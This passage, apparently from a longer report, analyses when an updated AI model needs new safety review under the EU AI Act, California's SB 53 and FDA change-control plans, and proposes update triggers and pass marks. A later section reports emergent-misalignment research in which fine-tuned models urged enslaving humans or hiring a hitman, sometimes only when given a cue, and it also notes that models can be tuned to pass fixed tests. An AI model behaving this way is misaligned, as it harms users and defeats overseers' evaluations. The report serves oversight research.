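Inspection is harder to arrange voluntarily. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers could confirm that Anthropic considered whether a model was "significantly more capable", but they do not judge whether its conclusion was right. A fixed time limit would help, because it forces a developer to re-examine a model even if it has misjudged every update. Anthropic's three-to-six-month reports do this, and they are the part of its present policy that depends least on its own judgement.

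## Legal triggers for a modified AI model

The law sets some of the triggers for reviewing a modified AI model, and developers can't change these as they can their own safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning products with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their triggers differ, so a change can make a product legally new under one set of rules and have no effect under the other. In the United States, the triggers are in state laws and leave more to the developer.

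### High-risk systems in the EU

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does this assessment itself.

Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if either of these is true:

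- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified, even if the system stays with the customer already using it. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance.

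Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, has a lower threshold than the article. It treats a system as new if a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider whose tests show that a changed system still complies could therefore decide that the article requires no new assessment, even though the possibility of an effect is enough under the recital, much as it is under the FDA's rule for changed medical devices. Only the article is binding, but courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

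The test covers more than changes to the model itself. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists changes that could affect compliance, including a new source of training data, a software library upgrade, a redesigned screen and a different staff procedure for overriding the system.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and border control, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products such as industrial machinery, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months, respectively.

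### Hard cases in recruitment and hospitals

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several hypothetical cases. The paper is from the think tank CERRE, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project.

In one case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to consider existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify:

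- The retailer uses it for every job it advertises. More people are affected, but the software is the same.
- The HR department retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups.
- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects its accuracy.

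The last of these matters most for AI developers' updates. If the tool connects to an alias, the vendor could become responsible for a substantial modification that it did not make and might not know about. Pinning the tool to a fixed snapshot avoids this until the developer retires that snapshot.

The provider's original assessment largely determines which later changes count as unforeseen. As Schnurr points out, providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but covers more updates. It could also cover too much if the provider describes future changes so vaguely that almost anything fits.

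In another of Schnurr's cases, patients could be at risk even though no system has been substantially modified. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system, as it had planned in advance, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives a different range of risk scores from the one its vendor tested, so it may perform worse although it hasn't changed. The Act's test applies to one system at a time, and reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX missed its faults partly because they examined changes separately.

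Ferrario (2026) also discusses what makes an updated system "the same" one in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. In one example, a provider retrains a hospital triage system every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree.

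Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly, and its overall level of performance against them. By that standard, the triage system has probably become a new one, unless the provider had planned the changes. The standard seems too strict in one respect, because an update that raised a system's overall performance to a higher level would also make it new. But it helps explain why stable accuracy can't settle the argument, since accuracy is only one of the requirements.

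Twelve healthcare institutions have licences for the system in the example, and if their engineers make different changes, there could soon be twelve versions. Ferrario argues that the Act has no auditable test of its own for whether two copies count as the same system, so it may be unclear whether evidence about one copy applies to another.

### When a general-purpose model becomes someone else's

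A company can create a high-risk system without changing the model. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Schnurr considers the legal position less clear when HR staff use an ordinary office assistant to summarise CVs, or when an AI agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. General-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare the new use with. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

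The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold for when a "downstream modifier", a company that adapts somebody else's model, takes on a provider's legal duties. The threshold is reached when the modification uses one third as much computation as was used to train the original model.

As a worked example, suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

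6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A modifier would therefore become a provider if it used more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens, a fairly large dataset for the purpose, uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if they can't estimate it, they should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others. For the model above, which falls below 10²⁵, this fallback would probably be about 3.3 × 10²², roughly one-sixtieth of the real threshold. A modifier that knows less about the original model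 may therefore face a stricter rule.

Lawyers and the European Commission describe the one-third figure differently. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats it as a rule of thumb and says the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describes a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that used very little computation to make a model much more dangerous could cite the FAQ in its defence.

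A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

These triggers don't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the developer does to its model after the main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o as heavily as it liked without making it legally new. It would still have to keep assessing the model's risks, because that duty lasts for the whole lifecycle of a model with systemic risk.

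### Material changes under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet that duty. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has turned the Code into a sample policy that developers can adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and again whenever there "are or will be" material changes to any of the following:

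- what the model can do;
- how it tends to behave;
- its configuration;
- its "affordances", such as the tools it can use;
- the reasons for considering its risks acceptable.

This trigger is much better than the one-third rule because it includes behaviour, which several developers' own triggers leave out, and could cover a new system prompt that involves no training. Under METR's sample, developers also run lighter tests after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools, and each time effective compute doubles. Anthropic's old policy set that last threshold at a fourfold increase. However, METR warns that its sample may not fully match the Code. Developers also still decide what "material" means.

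A developer must also repeat the full assessment of its most capable models every six months. METR's sample allows largely the same exceptions as OpenAI's governance framework, including one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

A developer whose model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code can rely on its evaluation of another model. The developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the developer can skip independent external evaluation, and that qualifying depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

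The idea resembles a 510(k) clearance, except that the developer must already have shown that the earlier model complies with the Code. This safeguard should prevent a chain of comparisons from leading back to a model that nobody assessed. But benchmarks are a weak basis for the comparison when an update changes behaviour. For example, a smaller model could qualify as "safer" because it scores lower on every test of hacking skill, yet be much more willing to help a criminal.

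The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

### Compute as a measure of change

Under the one-third rule, a company can calculate in advance how much computation a modification will need, and it doesn't have to argue with a regulator about which benchmarks matter. The high threshold also spares small businesses from a provider's paperwork when they fine-tune a model to answer questions about their products. The Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold.

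However, the rule is a very poor guide to whether a model needs new safety tests. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the data. Someone who downloads a model's weights and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests might use less than 0.001 per cent of the original computation. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler required no training. Conversely, a company could use a great deal of computation to teach a model more languages without making it noticeably more dangerous.

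Small modifications can also add up. If five companies in turn each add training worth 10% of the original computation, the last model has had 50% more training than the original, but no company has reached the one-third threshold. Regulators could add the modifications together, as the FAA does with an aircraft's successive weight increases, but the later companies would need to know what the earlier ones had done.

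A fair defence of the rule is that it only decides who has a provider's duties. This defence works when the original developer hosts the model and can see how customers have changed it. It doesn't work well for models that anyone can download, because the original developer may never learn of a dangerous modification, and the modification is far below the threshold that would give those duties to the person who made it.

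### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. This is weaker than a common standard, because a developer can choose a criterion that few of its updates will meet. But large developers must also follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because it is much easier to catch a developer ignoring a clear trigger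 than a vague one, the law may discourage the precise rules that would be most useful to outsiders.

SB 53 uses compute differently from the EU guidelines. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Repeated updates can therefore bring a model within the law, but the law does not use compute to determine which updates are substantial.

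New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's approach, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could be especially useful if they examine updates for which a developer decided not to publish a new report.

### A trigger with three parts

Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard found that outsiders can't match a deployed model to its safety evaluation, propose replacing words such as "material" with three kinds of trigger:

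| Trigger | What activates it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift past a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability appears | Re-evaluate the model fully |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Changed component | The developer alters a system prompt, classifier, tool, routing rule, reasoning budget or similar part | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

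The component trigger is the easiest to enforce, because a developer knows when it has edited a prompt and doesn't have to judge whether the edit matters. It would also cover most changes that the compute threshold misses. Under the proposal, the developer does more work when there is more evidence of a problem, so a routine edit needs only a log entry.

The drift trigger may be too weak. If an update made a model flatter its users or encourage their delusions but didn't change its refusals or benchmark scores, the developer would only have to update its documentation. Some kinds of drift should lead to a full re-evaluation. The proposal also doesn't specify a fixed version to compare each update with, so drift could accumulate if the baseline moved with every release.

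Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count. They expect developers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs and expose them to more audits. They also warn that developers could optimise their models for the fixed tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal suits models that developers host themselves much better than models that anyone can download and modify. Outsiders could check compliance only if developers' contracts let them run tests, so Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest.

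### Telling users about smaller changes

A change can be too small to trigger a new review but still matter to someone who relies on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with a hypothetical AI system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months, the hospitals' CT scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the system to adapt to it. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often than before.

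Doctors in an emergency department have no time to study how a model works. They learn from experience when to trust it, and after the update some of what they learned is wrong. In the example, a doctor who doesn't know about the update makes a bad decision four days after it, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that its system complied with the law and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

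Ferrario and Hatherley do not want providers to announce every update, because users would soon ignore the notices. Instead, the provider would measure the system on several dimensions, such as accuracy and performance for particular groups, and disclose an update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the set after update *i*, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold stricter than the legal one. In the simplest version, Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose an update raises overall accuracy from 90% to 92% and the share of over-75s recommended for transfer from 30% to 42%. The distance is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, which would exceed a threshold of 0.10 and trigger a notice to the doctors. If the provider measured only overall accuracy, the distance would be 0.02, too small to trigger a notice.

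To protect users, providers should compare each update with both the system at deployment and the version it replaces. If the rule requires only the first comparison, a provider could restore the original system after doctors have spent a year getting used to a changed one, and no notice would be required because the distance from the original would be zero.

The notice could be a short banner on the triage screen, saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a link to the details. Auditors would get a much fuller record. This split fits well with Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger, under which developers would log every changed part without having to interrupt users each time.

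Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested whether such notices improve doctors' decisions, and they list this as future work. The provider would choose the measurements and the threshold, and might prefer not to disclose that its product has changed. Their proposal would at least require the provider to document each decision not to notify users, so that someone could review it after an accident.

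## Approving a range of changes in advance

Under all the triggers described so far, someone has to judge each finished change, when the developer has already paid for it and wants to release it. The alternative is to agree beforehand on a range of changes, the tests for them and the results the changes must achieve. A later change that stays within the range and passes its tests then needs no new review.

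In 2019, the FDA proposed approving a range of changes to AI-enabled medical devices in advance, under the name "predetermined change control plan", and Congress authorised such plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the procedure in detail. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, removing its references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group, a consulting firm. The new edition keeps the same three-part plan.

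### What goes into a plan

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new filing.

A predetermined change control plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the reason for it. The company also states whether people or software will install the updates, whether every device will get the same one, and how often to expect them. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the company can test. Retraining on more data of the same kind and adding support for another make of scanner are both suitable. Some new inputs, such as the patient's age, may also be acceptable.

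The modification protocol then explains how the company will make and check each change:

- **Data.** The company describes how it will collect new cases, establish the correct answer for each, and keep the test cases away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining.** It specifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Testing.** It sets the measurements, statistical methods and pass marks. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one.
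- **Release.** It explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

The last part is the impact assessment. The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

### An alarm for intensive care

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors heart signals, blood pressure and other readings in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and the share of real episodes the software detects must stay within a set margin of the original version's.

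The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. If tests show fewer false alarms and rule out a detection rate below 88%, the company can release the new version. The company updates the label, informs users and keeps the evidence in its own records. A version that detects only 85% of episodes fails, even if it halves false alarms.

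In another version of the example, the company finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan covered the retraining, but the company would need a new submission before claiming prediction as a use of the device, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

The other examples draw similar lines:

| Software | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
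|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion analysis | Running on phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
| Feeding-tube checks on X-rays | Better detection after retraining | Also looking for air around the lung |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
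| Cancer imaging used with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | A new patient population; a new dosing regimen for the drug |

The ventilator example shows that a permitted change also has to follow the agreed method. The company had planned the retraining, but it could not use the reference standard it had promised, so it needed a new submission.

### Limits and missed pass marks

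A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA also generally excludes new indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, because it is hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective. Software that retrains itself is eligible in principle, but the agency suggests firm limits on what the software can change.

If an update misses its pass mark, the company must record the failure and leave that change out. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Lowering the pass mark would mean amending the plan, which generally requires a new authorisation. The company can still ask the FDA to authorise the update separately. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA may treat its device as adulterated and misbranded, and can then seize it or seek an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA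 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the 2025 edition for manufacturers and warn that some modifications will still need a new submission.

Congress also limited drift. A manufacturer that cites a device with a plan as the predicate for a new device must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears a later 510(k) for the updated device, that version can also become a predicate. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes already made under the plan, so a plan with weak pass marks could still allow a worse version to become a predicate.

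### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. A page in the trade publication Medtech Insight, *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*, gives a higher figure of around 107 devices but not the basis for it. That count may include devices without AI, since the law allows plans for those too.

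*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, an explanation of how the company would notify users for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%. The study concerned public reporting, so the FDA may have seen more. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss, and only 30% used direct correspondence.

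Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Timing may be part of the reason, since the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. Manufacturers may also prefer to document a change in a letter to file when they can justify one, because a plan requires them to predict their updates and commit to pass marks early. None of these figures show whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster.

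### An update to a lung-scan reader

One company, IMVARIA, has published the results of an update it made under its plan. Its product, Fibresolve, reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if that information is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of them from IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

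Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 2 detected 37. Of the other 217 patients, version 1 correctly ruled out the disease in 188 and version 2 in 191. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points on either measure. Allowing for chance, the data were compatible with a loss of at most about 1 point, so the update met this requirement. It also had to meet the original device's fixed targets of detecting more than 30% of cases and correctly ruling out the disease in more than 80% of other patients.

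The update probably did no harm, but the margin for passing was generous. A 10-point loss in detection would have meant missing about eight more patients, nearly a quarter of those version 1 had found. The update also passed without improving detection among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, for whom both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair. But if the company tests version 3 on those patients too, it will know more about what passes, so the test will be less independent. The FDA wants companies that reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

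The company also has to notice if a new version gets worse in use. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

### Comparability protocols for drugs

Drug companies have had a similar option for longer. Under section 314.70, a company can submit a comparability protocol that describes the tests it will run for a type of manufacturing change and the results that would show no harm to the drug. The FDA must approve the protocol first, either in the original application or in a supplement.

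An approved protocol can justify a lower reporting tier for a change. Suppose a company wants to move production of a sterile injection to another plant, which would normally need approval before the company could sell the product made there. With an approved protocol, the FDA might agree to a supplement with 30 days' notice. The slow part of the review would then take place while the company was still preparing the new plant. The international guideline Q12 describes the same two steps, approval of the protocol and then reporting of the change. If the results miss the agreed criteria, the change returns to its ordinary tier.

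The drug protocol usually reduces the filing required for a change, so the company still has to show the FDA its results. The device plan removes that filing, and the maker of a 510(k) device can keep its results in its own files until its next submission. The drug protocol is a better model for AI, because an outsider would see every result without having to approve every release.

### The EU exemption for planned changes

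The EU's AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first conformity assessment. The provider must describe the change and the measures that will keep the system compliant in the technical documentation required by Annex IV. Other high-risk systems can also benefit from planning, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

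*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider could list support for a new brand of scanner and the minimum accuracy required, or write only that it will "periodically retrain the model to improve performance". Most providers assess their own systems, so there may be no outsider to reject the vaguer description before release.

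Medical AI must also comply with the EU's medical device rules, which have no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". A manufacturer could plan a change well enough to satisfy the AI Act and still need to discuss it with the body that certified the device. The same paper calls the FDA's plan the most developed reference point, and European guidance could usefully adopt its requirement that planned changes be specific and have testable results.

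### An outline plan for model refreshes

The exemption in Article 43(4) applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such, but a developer could still write a plan for its routine post-training refreshes. The following outline is an illustration, and a developer would need evidence from its past updates to choose the real numbers.

The baseline would be one snapshot that had passed a full review, with its system prompt, classifiers, tools and other settings on record. The plan would then permit:

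- more training with reward signals that the review covered, each weighted within a stated range;
- newer training examples from the same kinds of source;
- corrections to dates, facts and product names in the system prompt;
- a reasoning budget within the range already tested;
- a lower score at which the safety classifier blocks a request.

The developer would run fixed test sets on the original snapshot, the version now in use and the candidate. An outside evaluator would keep some of the questions secret.

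| Test set | Pass mark for the candidate |
|---|---|
| Requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Refuses at least 98%, and at most 1 point less often than either earlier version |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | Refuses at most 2 points more often than either earlier version |
| Users' false claims and bad plans | Endorses them at most 1 point more often than either earlier version |
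| Conversations with users in distress | Gives no more seriously harmful answers than either earlier version, as judged by clinicians |
| Dangerous-capability tests with refusals removed | Stays below the developer's alert threshold |

A candidate would have to pass every test, and the developer would log every candidate that failed. Otherwise the developer could keep training new candidates until one passed by luck.

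Some changes would always be outside the plan, however good the test results:

- a new base model or a new reward signal;
- a tool that lets the model act on the outside world;
- a retrained or more permissive safety classifier;
- release of the weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model;
- a version for a new group of users, such as children;
- any change to the plan itself, including its tests and pass marks.

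The plan would expire after six months or five refreshes, whichever came first, and the developer would then carry out a new full review. The developer could restore the last approved version at any time.

### Where the comparison with devices is weak

An alarm has a stated use, so the FDA can tell that predicting instability is outside the alarm's plan. A chatbot's users decide what to do with it, and the same model might help one person debug software and advise another to stop taking medication. The most important limit on a device plan, "no new intended use", would therefore rule out very little for a chatbot. A developer could list the uses its tests cover, but people would still use the model for other things.

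A chatbot also has no single measure of accuracy. Fibresolve's testers had a diagnosis for each patient, supported by surgical tissue in 94.7% of cases. There is no comparable way to establish the right answer when someone asks whether to leave a marriage, and sensible judges will disagree. Developers can count refusals and factual errors fairly well, but if none of their tests include long conversations, a refresh could pass them all and still make the model manipulative in those conversations.

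The impact assessment would also be harder. A device maker retraining a model that finds misplaced feeding tubes can list most of the ways the update might go wrong. An AI developer's refresh can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose, so an assessment made before training would be partly guesswork. The plan would have to rely more on tests of the finished model and on monitoring after release.

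Finally, no regulator approves a plan for a general-purpose model, so the developer would write, apply and amend it alone. A plan published before training would still be useful, because outsiders could see whether the developer had changed a pass mark after seeing the results. In California, a large developer that put its refresh plan in its safety framework might also face a penalty under SB 53 for ignoring it. However, the developer could choose pass marks that almost any refresh would meet.

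## Testing an updated model against the old one

Pass marks only help if the tests cover whatever the update might have changed, and nobody can confidently list those possible changes for an AI model. Engineers can usually trace which parts of an aircraft a change affects, but in a trained network the same weights contribute to answers about cooking, medicine and computer code, so retraining on one subject can change how the model handles the others.

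### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw, and none warned the user. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman.

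On eight selected questions, the modified GPT-4o gave misaligned answers (roughly, harmful or hostile to people) 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a modified version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

This behavior did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself. A reviewer checking the training data for violent or extremist text would have found nothing wrong.

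Refusal tests would probably have missed the problem too, because the models usually still refused openly harmful requests, and they gave their worst answers to innocent questions.

### How general the effect is

Later studies have reproduced the effect but found it less consistent than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also noted that the original researchers had picked their eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6% instead of 20%.

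In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each of the 104 resulting models with the model it started from. They found no clear link between model size and misalignment. The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement about size. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in any of their models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, but other datasets had large effects on some of the smaller models.

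Superficial features of the data can also change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct its misalignment, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the corrected model misaligned again.

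Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early avoids misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because misalignment in their test model appeared while its coding performance was still changing. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven cases they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. However, they counted a version as safe if it was not significantly more misaligned than its twin, and a small test can easily miss a real difference.

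These experiments show that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to what needs testing. They don't show that ordinary updates often do this kind of damage, because they all used deliberately bad data, which a developer would try to keep out of a routine refresh. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could use this to choose test questions, but it is not strong enough evidence to justify leaving other behaviour untested.

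### Misalignment that needs a cue

A developer can test an updated model on many subjects and still miss the damage if the prompts look too unlike the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to what happens when bad examples slip into a real training set. With 20% insecure code in the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

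The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Further training on good data reduces misalignment but may not remove it completely. A model trained first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations still gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time on standard prompts and 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt.

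Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a technique Anthropic has used in its own training. The developer tells the model to misbehave during training, so that it associates the bad behaviour with that instruction and behaves well without it. GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code did well on standard tests, but several system prompts that did not ask for bad behaviour brought the misalignment back. One of the most effective described the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", a phrase from the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The same prompt did not make the original GPT-4.1 misaligned.

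A system prompt that is safe with one set of weights can be unsafe with the next, so the developer has to test the combination it plans to release. The developer should also put some of the safety questions into the format of the new training data. For example, if the model was trained on customer-service chats, some of the questions should come up in the middle of such a chat.

### What a mathematical guarantee can cover

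A developer would need fewer tests if it could prove that an update had left certain behaviour intact. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a safe region around a model's current weights before anyone updates it. In the simplest version, each weight has a lower and an upper limit. For every set of weights θ′ within those limits, the model must satisfy

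E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures failure on an example *x* with correct answer *y*, E is the average over a stated population of examples, and δ is the highest acceptable failure rate. The method calculates, for each test example, the worst result that any permitted weights could produce. If an update pushes a weight past its limit, the software resets the weight to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee then holds whatever data the developer used for the update.

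It covers only the chosen measure on the chosen population. A proof that a model still detects hate speech as well as before is no evidence about whether it flatters people. The developer also has to estimate the average from a sample, which requires a safety allowance. For a failure rate measured on N random examples, with confidence 1 − β, the allowance is

√[ln(1/β) / (2N)]

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee a failure rate below 5%, a developer would have to show a worst-case failure rate of at most about 1.1% on the sample. Reducing the allowance to 1 point takes about 15,000 examples.

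The calculation also becomes less precise as networks get deeper. The limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers effectively can't change, which may prevent the improvement the developer wanted. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for recognising digits and small images, detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of reviews. In the harder image test, they updated only the network's last layer after the first task. Guarantees about a chatbot's free-form answers are still a long way off.

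### Failures hidden by an unchanged average

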